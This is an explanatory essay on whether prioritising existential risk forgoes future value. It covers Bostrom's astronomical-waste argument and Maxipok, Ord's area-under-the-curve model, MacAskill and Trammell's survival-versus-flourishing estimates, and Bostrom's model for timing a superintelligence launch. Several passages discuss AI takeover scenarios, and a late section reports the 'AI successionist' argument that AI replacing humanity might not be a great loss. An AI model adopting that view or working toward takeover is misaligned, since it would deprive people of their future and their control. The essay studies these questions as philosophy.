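# Whether prioritising existential risk can forgo future value or worsen long-term outcomes

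## The case for putting existential risk first

An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce what it could achieve. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Over roughly two decades, several philosophers have argued that people who want to do as much good as possible should work on lowering these risks first. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2003.

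Some philosophers from the same circle now doubt that avoiding existential catastrophe is very nearly all that matters. They agree that such a catastrophe would be terrible, and they care about the far future as much as Bostrom does.

### Longtermism and expected value

The priority grows out of longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly. Strong longtermism holds that these effects matter most in the most important decisions. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley observe that an astronomical number of people could still come to exist, and add the moral claim that the importance of a benefit or harm does not depend on when it happens. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out that humans would have over 200,000 years left if we last as long as a typical mammal species, and that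 the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years.

Strong longtermism can be a claim about value or about duty, as Thornley's *Summary* of that paper makes clear. Someone might accept that an action would do the most good and still deny that anyone has to perform it.

Since nobody knows how the future will go, longtermists compare actions by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a trillion people will live after this century if humanity survives it, and some project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The project's expected value is a trillion times one millionth, or a million lives. A health programme certain to save a thousand people today has an expected value of a thousand lives. By this measure the project is a thousand times better, even though it will almost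 certainly make no difference. Some people distrust expected value for this reason, but the writers in this debate mostly accept it and argue about what to include in the calculation.

A large future alone doesn't give an action a large expected value, because the effects of most actions fade. An effect that fades in fifty years adds no value in the billion years after that. Existential catastrophes are different. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that one could happen in our own time and would rule out any later recovery, but that people could prevent it by concerted effort. Work to prevent a catastrophe in the next few decades can therefore have an expected value that grows with the size of the whole future.

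### The argument from astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with the loss caused by delaying expansion into space. Stars are burning now, and their energy goes unused. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with lives worth living, so each year of delay means fewer such lives.

To estimate the cost, Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and put the number of its stars at about 10¹³. With advanced nanotechnology, he supposed, a civilisation could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If computers can run minds like ours, the number that could exist at any one time is

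10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each life lasts a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, he also gives an estimate based on biological humans. If each star supported ten billion of them, the supercluster would hold 10²³, and each second of delay would still forgo more than ten trillion lives. His argument relies only on the numbers being huge, not on their exact values.

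Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology. Any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades, whereas extinction would forfeit the billions of years that galaxies last. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

He does not print the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let P be the probability that the civilisation gets started, v the value it produces per year, and T the number of years it lasts. Its expected value is P × v × T. A delay of d years costs P × v × d. Raising the probability by a small amount Δ gains Δ × v × T. The gain and the cost are equal when

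d = Δ × T ÷ P.

If Δ is one percentage point and T is a billion years, the tolerable delay d is ten million years, even if success was otherwise certain. The tolerable delay is longer if success was less than certain or the galaxies last more than a billion years. Bostrom therefore concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being. For them, he writes, maximising expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

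Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed is hard to fault on its own assumptions, but it holds v, the quality of future lives, constant. He assumes that those lives would be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. He does not ask how far above that minimum the lives would be, or whether anyone today could affect this. A permanent rise in v would be multiplied by T, the length of the future, just as a rise in P, the chance of survival, is. So although the length of the future makes any loss from delay comparatively small, it gives safety no advantage over quality.

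(The title has since drifted from its meaning. Many later writers use "astronomical waste" for the loss if civilisation never expands at all, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* observes, where Bostrom meant the cost of expanding late.)

The argument also assumes that people who do not yet exist matter morally, but it does not require utilitarianism. Bostrom allows that value might lie in noble character or beauty as well as happiness, so long as a significant part of it keeps increasing as the number of people grows. He also allows some discounting of later benefits.

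Bostrom reaches a different conclusion on a person-affecting view, which he takes to mean that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist, and that a merely possible person loses nothing by never being born. On this view, extinction would deprive each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003 of an average of perhaps forty years of life. Bostrom grants that preventing this vast disaster, comparable in scale to world poverty or disease, would be very important but would not dominate all other concerns. However, if people alive today have even a 1% chance of surviving to benefit from space settlement, he thinks a person-affecting utilitarian has an enormous stake in both safety and speed, because people will die of old age while they wait.

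There are other grounds for rejecting the argument. The philosopher Hilary Greaves stresses how controversial it is to claim that early extinction would be very bad, or bad at all. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness may doubt this claim. Someone who thinks the harm humans do to other animals outweighs the good in human lives may doubt it too.

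### Maxipok

Bostrom had already expressed this priority as a rule in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, and he restated it in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The rule, which he named Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He meant it for people pursuing the good impartially. He wrote that it is at best a rule of thumb, since there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe.

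A rule of thumb can survive a few exceptions, so critics of Maxipok have to show that it misleads often, or in decisions where a great deal is at stake. They can point out that an "OK" outcome covers everything from a future that only just avoids catastrophe to the best one anybody could reach, and that a person who follows Maxipok to the letter has no reason to prefer one of these to another.

### Where the line falls

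Maxipok divides all possible futures into those with an existential catastrophe and those without, so a great deal depends on how the term is defined. Greaves considers the simplest definition, the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, and finds it too narrow. A nuclear war might leave survivors who never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or an oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. People would still exist in both cases, but the loss might be nearly as great as in extinction.

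Most definitions, including Bostrom's and Ord's, therefore refer to the loss of humanity's potential, but it is not obvious what potential is. Greaves gives a counterexample to defining it as the best future that remains possible. A totalitarian government takes over the world, and there is only about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it before humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not shrunk, yet most people would want to call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

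Greaves prefers to work with expected value. On her account an event is an existential catastrophe if

(expected value lost through the event) > α × (expected value lost if humanity went extinct at once, without pain),

where α is some large fraction. The loss has to be one that the event brings about. Suppose a dictatorship is secretly permanent and the public finds out. The discovery destroys everybody's hopes, but on Greaves's preferred reading it is only evidence of a catastrophe that happened earlier. As for α, she suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would be reasonable too. She doesn't try to settle the matter, because the everyday concept is just as vague.

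Ord is at the strict end of that range. In his model, an existential catastrophe leaves a future worth close to nothing, and he counts an event as one only if no more than about a tenth of the future's value remains.

William MacAskill, one of the founders of the effective altruism movement, and the economist Philip Trammell draw a far stricter line. Their model, in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to MacAskill's essays on the subject, divides the value of the future into Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do avoid one. They define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go and set its value at 100%. A future is near-worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They decided against drawing the line at exactly zero because a world ruled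 by misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth precisely nothing, so nearly all the work longtermists now do to prevent such a world would have counted as work on Flourishing.

A permanent world dictatorship worth 5% of the best feasible future would count as survival for MacAskill and Trammell, since 5% is fifty times the width of their band. Ord measures against the future we would otherwise have had, rather than the best feasible one, and would call the dictatorship a catastrophe if it kept less than a tenth of that future's value. If we are heading for a future worth 80% of the best, the dictatorship keeps about 6% of its value and is a catastrophe by Ord's standard. If we are heading for one worth only 20% of the best, the dictatorship keeps a quarter of its value and doesn't qualify. (It would still qualify for Greaves with α at 50%, treating the expected future as the one we are heading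 for.) So two people could agree on every fact about the dictatorship and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, because one of them is more pessimistic about the alternative.

Some of the disagreement over Maxipok is therefore about definitions. The same work to prevent permanent dictatorship may count as reducing existential risk by Ord's definition and as promoting Flourishing by MacAskill's.

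A broad definition of existential catastrophe can cover even more than that. Greaves describes a case in which humanity may or may not reach some very good condition. If the future is worth 80 with the condition and 10 without it, extinction is worth 0, and the chances of reaching the condition are even, then the expected value is 45. Missing the condition would reduce that to 10, a loss of more than three quarters, which counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50%. Helping to bring the condition about therefore reduces existential risk. Greaves adds that this works less well where the failure is not really an event, as when humanity never gets round to settling space. Still, the broader the definition, the closer Maxipok comes to advising people to make the future as good as possible, and the less there is to object to. The objections have most force against someone who counts only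 futures of near-zero value as existential catastrophes. MacAskill and Trammell think their strict version captures how people actually use the concept.

### Human extinction, total extinction and AI takeover

The term "extinction" is also ambiguous. Human extinction is the end of *Homo sapiens* and its descendants, perhaps including people who have become digital. Total extinction is the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. A pandemic could kill every human but leave other animals alive, and one of those species might evolve to build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. MacAskill and Trammell think this is more likely than not.

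AI takeover could cause human extinction but not total extinction, because the AI systems would themselves be intelligent and would have come from Earth. Whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI systems do afterwards. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a superintelligence that makes the future almost worthless but keeps some humans alive, much as we conserve giant pandas. That would be an existential catastrophe without human extinction. Conversely, Greaves argues that replacing humans with another intelligent and sentient species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even AI systems that feel nothing might create large numbers of other beings with excellent lives.

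In the Surviving and Flourishing model, takeover by a valueless superintelligence counts as failing to survive, whether or not any humans live through it. Forethought, the research organisation that published the model, says this explicitly in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) informally describes Surviving as avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. By the numerical test, however, a takeover that killed everyone and led to a future worth 2% of the best feasible one would count as survival, which most people who work on AI risk would find a strange use of the word.

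### Two charges against the priority

The objection that prioritising existential risk forgoes value concerns the v that Bostrom held fixed. MacAskill argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because a future that avoids it could be wonderful by present standards and still have only a small fraction of the value of the best feasible future. If people alive now can make a lasting difference to how much of that value their descendants achieve, then those who work only on existential risk leave some of it, perhaps most of it, unpursued.

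Critics argue that putting existential risk first can do harm by leading people to choose the worse option. Some ways of lowering existential risk might also permanently lower the value of the future that survives. MacAskill and Assadi, who restate Maxipok more precisely before arguing against it, give the example of a world government that removes a small risk of extinction but imposes a degree of authoritarian rule on all later generations. A person following Maxipok would vote for this government whatever its terms, as long as the loss of freedom was not itself an existential catastrophe.

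## Other lasting changes compared with preventing catastrophe

Bostrom argued that safety matters more than speed. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead objected that this does not make safety more important than every other way of shaping the far future. He accepted that maximising humanity's long-term potential matters most. But he rejected the conclusion that the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk, because reducing that risk might not be the most effective way to maximise the potential.

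Social norms, values and political systems might also persist for a very long time, and people alive today could leave them better or worse. Beckstead called any such change in how the future unfolds a trajectory change, and treated preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example. Many people now use the term only for other kinds of lasting change. He revised the argument by replacing references to reducing existential risk with the phrase "change our development trajectory", so that it concluded that the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions change the trajectory. This conclusion is harder to dispute than the original because it claims less.

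He granted that preventing extinction would be better than improving a norm so that the future is a millionth better. But the size of a problem is only weak evidence about where to work, because we also need to know how much effort already goes into it and how much difference more effort would make. He suspected that broad measures, such as better education, science and political institutions, might do well on these criteria.

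Bostrom replied that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best", which is true but useless. He added that many bad trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes under his definition, which includes getting permanently stuck in a radically poor state. He thought the concept of existential catastrophe is useful to the extent that likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad. Extinction divides futures in this way, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. He accepted that we would need a more complicated calculation if futures instead varied continuously in quality. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* later gave the name Dichotomy to the assumption that futures fall into these two groups whatever we do.

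The two men mostly agreed about the logic. Beckstead answered that the size of the future cannot by itself show that reducing existential risk should come first, unless we can be highly confident that surviving civilisations will converge on something close to the best outcome. That seems right, because a long future multiplies the value of a lasting rise in quality just as it multiplies the value of a higher chance of survival. We need to measure both on the same scale to choose between them.

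### The area under the curve

Ord builds such a scale by graphing the value of humanity at each moment, say in units per year, against time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. If the future lasts T years at an average of v̄ units per year, the total is v̄ × T. A change to our trajectory is worth the area between the old curve and the new one.

The method requires that we can add up value and assign each part of it to a time. Many theories of value allow this, including the view that we should maximise total well-being, but a theory that ranks futures by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives does not. Ord gives later value the same weight as earlier value. He also warns that the graph covers only value, so anyone who believes in unbreakable moral rules must consider those separately.

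He then defines four idealised changes. An advancement makes humanity reach every future stage a fixed number of years sooner. A speed-up makes everything happen faster from now on, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain adds a fixed amount of value to every future year. An enhancement raises the value of every future year by the same percentage.

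The value of an advancement or a speed-up depends heavily on whether it changes when humanity ends. Faster progress won't change that date if the end comes from the sun burning out, but will bring it forward if humanity destroys itself with some future invention. In the formulas below, v₀ is the value per year now and vₑ is the value per year at the end.

| Change | Value added if the end date is fixed | Value added if the end date comes forward too |
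|---|---|---|
| Advancement of d years | (vₑ − v₀) × d | −v₀ × d |
| Speed-up by a factor s | (vₑ − v̄) × (1 − 1/s) × T | −v̄ × (1 − 1/s) × T |
| Gain of g per year | g × T | no separate case |
| Enhancement by a factor k | (k − 1) × v̄ × T | no separate case |

The formulas for advancements and for speed-ups with a fixed end are approximations for small changes. Gains and enhancements have only one formula each because they do not change the timing.

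The advancement formulas reflect the fact that bringing the future forward by a year means skipping one year at roughly today's level, v₀. If the end date is fixed, we gain a year at the end at roughly the final level, vₑ, in place of the skipped year. If the end date also comes a year earlier, we lose the skipped year and gain nothing in its place.

Suppose humanity will last a million years and value per year is 1 now, 10 at the end and 8 on average, so the whole future is worth 8 million. A one-year advancement adds 9 if the end date is fixed and subtracts 1 if it is not. A 1% speed-up adds about 20,000 if the end date is fixed and subtracts about 79,000 if it is not. A gain of 0.01 in each year's value adds 10,000, and a 1% enhancement adds 80,000.

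The advancement is worth so much less than the other changes because its value doesn't grow with the length of the future. Humanity would be a year ahead forever, but the total benefit would be about one year's worth of improvement, whether the future lasted a million years or a billion. The value of the other three changes grows in proportion to the length of the future. The value of enhancements also grows with the average height of the curve, which makes them especially important to anyone who expects the future to be far better than the present.

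### Survival on the same scale

Ord treats a reduction in existential risk as one more multiplier. He supposes that a catastrophe would happen soon, if at all, and that it would leave a future worth roughly nothing. If the chance of avoiding it is 80%, the expected value of the future is 80% of v̄ × T. Raising the chance to 81% multiplies this expected value by 81/80, or 1.0125. On these assumptions, that increase is worth the same as a permanent enhancement that makes every moment of the surviving future 1.25% better.

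This supports Beckstead's objection in principle. The formula gives survival no priority over quality, and someone who could achieve a permanent 2% enhancement ought to prefer that to the extra percentage point of survival. The size of the enhancement needed to match that point depends on how likely survival already is. If the chance of survival were only 20%, an extra percentage point would multiply expected value by 21/20, and matching it would take a 5% enhancement. A pessimist about survival therefore has more reason to work on survival, provided that gaining a percentage point takes the same effort.

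Advancements compare much less well. If the end date is fixed, and the average value of the future is about as large as the difference between its final value and today's, an advancement beats a rise in the chance of survival only when

d ÷ T > the proportional rise in the chance of survival.

If the future lasts a million years, a one-year advancement is therefore worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of survival. In the example above, the advancement adds 9 and the increase in survival chances adds 8. Ord thinks the increase in survival chances would be much easier to achieve. Bringing all forms of progress forward by a year might take something comparable to a year's work by everybody alive.

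Bostrom made the same trade-off in 2003, but for a longer future. If the future lasts a million years, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth a delay of 12,500 years, or 1.25% of that time.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

An enhancement has enormous value only if it is permanent, which here means that the improvement never goes away and would never have arrived without us. Ord calls a change that meets the second condition "contingent", and he considers this requirement a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements.

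A scientific discovery may benefit everyone who lives after it, but if somebody else would have made it thirty years later, the discoverer has added only thirty years of benefit. Beckstead made the same point about the light bulb, which another inventor would have produced if Edison had not. By contrast, the framers of the United States Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to change.

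Suppose a reformer makes life 1.25% better on a path that will last a million years, but the same reform would have happened anyway after a thousand years. If value per year is constant, the reformer has added 1.25% to a thousandth of the future, or 0.00125% of the total. If the chance of survival is 80%, that is equivalent to raising it by a thousandth of a percentage point. A true enhancement, where the reform would never have happened otherwise, would be worth a thousand times more.

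Speed-ups face the same difficulty. The agricultural revolution seems to have sped up history, but people in at least five parts of the world invented farming independently, so whoever did it first probably caused only an advancement. Ord is less sure about the phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once. He thinks the most promising enhancements are improvements to the values that guide humanity, made before those values become locked in.

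Existential catastrophes pass the test far more easily, because they are by definition impossible to recover from. This is probably the best reason the framework offers for putting existential risk first. But the definition guarantees only that the loss would be permanent, not that any particular person's work prevents it. A donor who pays for an asteroid survey that a government would have funded the next year removes only the risk of going that one year without it. To compare the two kinds of work fairly, people have to ask what would have happened without each.

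### What caution costs

Many ways of lowering existential risk involve slowing progress, and a delay is the reverse of an advancement. If humanity's end date is fixed, a delay of d years loses (vₑ − v₀) × d, where v₀ is the value per year now and vₑ is the value per year at the end. If the end date is also d years later, the delay gains v₀ × d.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord challenges the usual case for progress. Historians can show that progress has made lives longer, freer and richer, but their evidence doesn't settle whether it will also make humanity end sooner. If an asteroid or the death of the sun will end humanity, advancing progress by a year gives us an extra year at the final standard of living. If we will instead exhaust our resources, fail under accumulated bureaucracy or destroy ourselves in a war, advancing progress may just make that happen sooner. Ord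 compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means they hear one song fewer.

He does not conclude that progress is bad. In a note he points out that a fairly small chance of a fixed end date might be enough to make advancing it worthwhile. Let p be that chance. The expected value of advancing by d years is

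d × (p × vₑ − v₀),

which is positive whenever p is greater than v₀ ÷ vₑ. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, p has only to exceed 10%. For someone who expects anything like Bostrom's galaxies full of people, the final years could be so much better than ours that almost any chance would do. On that view delay probably does have a cost, even after allowing for the possibility that it postpones our end.

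Faster progress might also help by shortening dangerous periods. This can reduce what Bostrom calls state risk, which builds up for as long as we remain in a dangerous condition. But faster progress only brings forward transition risk, which comes with a particular step such as deploying a new technology. Ord doubts that escaping natural dangers sooner would help much. The fossil record suggests that they threaten us with extinction less than once in 1,000 centuries, and progress seems to have created larger dangers. He is more hopeful about advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, such as moral and institutional progress ahead of the technologies that could end civilisation.

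The value lost to a delay has to be weighed against what the delay achieves. Suppose a ten-year pause in some dangerous technology raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. If the future has a fixed end date a million years away, the pause loses about ten millionths of the future's value, while the extra safety adds 1.25%, which is 1,250 times as much. But this calculation assumes that the pause ends. Suppose there is some chance q that it becomes a permanent ban, and that this leaves humanity with almost none of the value it could have had. Ignoring the much smaller loss from the ten-year delay, the expected value is then about 81% × (1 − q) of the full amount, so the pause does more harm than good if q exceeds 1/81, or about 1.2%.

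Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Waiting gives researchers time to make AGI safer, but it also leaves humanity exposed to the other dangers that advanced AI might remove. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity.

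The rule is to wait while another year of safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than a year of other dangers lowers it. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and researchers can cut the remaining AI risk by a tenth each year, they should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1%, when another year of work would remove about 0.1 percentage points. If other dangers carry a 0.3% chance each year, they should wait only until the AI risk falls to about 3%.

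### Bostrom's model for people now alive

These comparisons include everyone who might ever live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the personal stake that people alive today have in faster development, and analyses it for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He counts only these people's interests, leaving the effects on future generations for another occasion, and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

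He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it increases life expectancy when

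(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, at the same quality as before, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

A more realistic question is how long to wait while the technology becomes safer. Bostrom assumes that people go on dying at a rate of one in 40 each year and that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk. His best waiting times include these:

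| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The rule is much the same as in Binder's model. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, safety work removes about two percentage points of risk in the first year. Ordinary deaths offset about two points, because one person in 40 dies who would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch. The gain and the loss nearly balance, so the best wait is short. If the starting risk is 50%, safety work removes five points in the first year and ordinary deaths offset little more than one, so the best wait lasts years.

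The two calculations differ in the risk they attach to a year's delay. For humanity as a whole, a year of waiting might bring a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from other causes, but for an average living person it brings a 2.5% chance of death. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching is justified under the impersonal calculation once the risk falls to about 1%. Under Bostrom's, which is based on the interests of people now alive, it is justified at about 19%, nearly twenty times the risk.

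Bostrom adds three refinements. People should usually wait longer if they care less about later years of life, because they have less to gain from the launch, and should wait less if life after the launch would be much better. He also allows for people who value an extra decade less when they already expect a very long life. With all three adjustments, if the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the remaining risk at launch is 20.6%.

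He regards the general pattern as robust, but the best launch time in a particular case can change a lot with the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If later years are discounted at 3% a year, it is better to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also made twice as good, launching at once is best again.

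In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving extra weight to the worst-off would generally shorten the wait, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time. He says that none of this is a policy recommendation and lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move development to less scrupulous countries, or turn into a permanent ban.

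### The critics

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says the policy these calculations point to is reckless. He thinks Bostrom is still responsible despite saying he was only exploring one moral perspective, since Bostrom chose which perspective to publish first. Häggström also objects to what the model leaves out. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000, perhaps because they care about future generations, as he does. Bostrom's paper also doesn't discuss consent, although Häggström thinks nobody should take such a step without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

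Jan Kulveit made a related criticism in a comment on a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a calculation in years of healthy life misses this even if only existing people count. Bostrom replied that he had discussed concern for relatives, which he thinks roughly cancels out because the young also want their parents to live. He said that a wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk. He doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

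The reply about relatives is reasonable. The reply about the end of the world is weaker, because a living person who wants humanity to continue has an interest in its survival, and Bostrom had set out to count the interests of living people. How much difference this would make is uncertain. One defender of the paper cited a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

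Another commenter observed that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case we might not be here. A third criticism starts from a footnote where Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Killing 97% of the population so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement under the basic model, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Few people would accept this. To rule it out, Bostrom would need to add a principle about fairness or rights to his sum of life-years.

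Bostrom acknowledges that if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, the best date to launch superintelligence might be much later. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, but he doesn't estimate its probability. Critics have complained about this omission because so much depends on the estimate.

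The case for prioritising existential risk depends on whose losses we count. Delay forgoes a tiny fraction of the value of a long future, but it could deprive many living people of most of the life they might have had. Someone who gives weight to both losses faces a conflict that neither model resolves.

### If AI systems inherit the future

Some people would settle the matter by denying that an AI takeover would be a great impersonal loss. Häggström mentions "AI successionists", who favour replacing humanity with AI, and makes clear that Bostrom is not one of them. The argument has force even for people who don't favour replacement. It builds on Greaves's point that other sentient beings could take our place without an existential catastrophe. A pandemic that ended civilisation might leave the stars' energy unused, but superintelligent AI systems would probably use it for their own purposes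 and might settle the galaxies as quickly as we would. If those systems had good lives, a takeover that killed everyone would still be a terrible crime against the people alive at the time, but it wouldn't be an astronomical loss, and Bostrom's calculations about living people would cover most of what was at stake.

One objection is that AI systems might use the stars without creating anything of value. They might have no experiences, or pursue goals that nobody has reason to care about. The argument would still fail if the AI civilisation were moderately good. If its future were worth 90% of the one humans would have created, the loss would be a tenth of an astronomical quantity. On Ord's scale, if humanity would otherwise have had an 80% chance of survival, losing a tenth of the future's value is as bad as cutting that chance to 72%. The loss is small only if AI systems would do almost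 exactly as well as humans, or better.

A defender can answer that this is not so unlikely, because there is no guarantee that humans would do well. If our descendants would achieve 90% of the value of the best feasible future, AI successors would have to do very well to match them. But if our descendants would achieve only 5%, AI successors could match them even with a future that is poor in absolute terms.

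## Survival and the quality of the future: how much is at stake in each

Ord's framework lets us weigh survival against quality, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much room there is to improve either. MacAskill and Trammell try to work this out in Forethought's *Supplement*. Their model has only two variables. S (Surviving) is the chance that we survive, and F (Flourishing) is the expected quality of the future if we survive.

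### Reducing the future to two numbers

MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, so total extinction scores 0. They set aside everything that happens before 2100, since longtermists think nearly all the value comes later. If something happens this century that guarantees a near-worthless future, there is almost nothing to add up. So

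expected value of the future ≈ S × (expected value if we survive this century).

A civilisation that gets through this century could still destroy itself in a later one. Let L be the chance that it doesn't, over something like the next billion years. A civilisation that fails after ten thousand years has had only a hundred-thousandth of that time, so MacAskill and Trammell count its value as roughly zero too. Then

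expected value of the future ≈ S × L × F,

where F is the expected value of a future that lasts. They assume that nothing we do now affects L. In that case L multiplies the value of every option by the same amount and can't change which option is best, so they drop it and are left with S × F. They also assume that F is positive, since otherwise it would be better not to survive.

The assumption about L is the weakest. In the discussion below Forethought's announcement of the essays, one commenter objected that surviving the 21st century is not enough, because a civilisation that still faces a steady risk afterwards will eventually die out. MacAskill replied that later risk reduces the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. This is true within the model, where an L of 50% halves both the gain from raising S and the gain from raising F.

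But people might be able to raise L itself, which could be better than either. MacAskill thinks the ways of doing so, such as making human decisions wiser, look more like work on Flourishing. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that settlements on other planets and around other stars would improve long-term safety far more than any increase in wisdom.

### Thirty-six to one

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill puts S at 80% and F at 10%, figures he says are close to his own view. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible future. If we ended all risk of a near-worthless future, it would rise to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. If we left the risk alone but made sure that any surviving future was the best feasible one, it would rise to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good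 as ending the risk.

In general, ending all risk gains (1 − S) × F, and perfecting quality gains S × (1 − F). Subtracting the first from the second leaves S − F. Quality therefore has the greater scale exactly when S is larger than F. In the example the two gains differ by 70 points, and so do S and F. The ratio between the gains is

S × (1 − F) ÷ [F × (1 − S)].

Someone who puts S at 30% and F at 50% gets the opposite answer. Ending all risk would then gain 35 points and perfecting quality only 15, so survival would be more than twice as large a problem.

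The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. Across the range that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable, it runs from 1.9 (when S is 65% and F is 50%) to 9,801 (when S is 99% and F is 1%). They settle on about 100. The range includes no case in which F is larger than S, so it can't reassure anyone who doubts that F is low.

*The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger who works for Forethought, reaches a similar result from different numbers. Suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction and, if we survive, a 10% chance of a near-best future and a 90% chance of one worth 1% as much. F is then 10.9%. Ending the extinction risk would gain about 1.1 points, and so would raising the chance of a near-best future from 10% to about 11.2%. The blogger gives this increase as 1.9 points rather than 1.2, which looks like a slip but doesn't affect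 the argument.

### Which worlds need saving

So far the calculation assumes that a world we save from catastrophe is as good, on average, as any other. Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) questions this. Violence may keep declining until humanity is permanently at peace, or human anger may always produce another world war. A war that ends civilisation is much more likely if people are incurably violent, so preventing nuclear war is more likely to save a violent world, whereas deflecting an asteroid saves an average one.

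MacAskill and Trammell later illustrate the idea with numbers. They suppose that our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. F therefore averages 10% and the risk averages 20%, as in the main example.

Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we had not prevented it. The probability that our world is badly run rises to

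(0.5 × 38%) ÷ (0.5 × 38% + 0.5 × 2%) = 95%,

and the expected quality of the future we have saved is

95% × 1% + 5% × 19% = 1.9%.

Ending all risk would then gain 0.38 points instead of 2, so work on survival is worth about a fifth as much as it seemed. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to apply a similar discount to work on quality.

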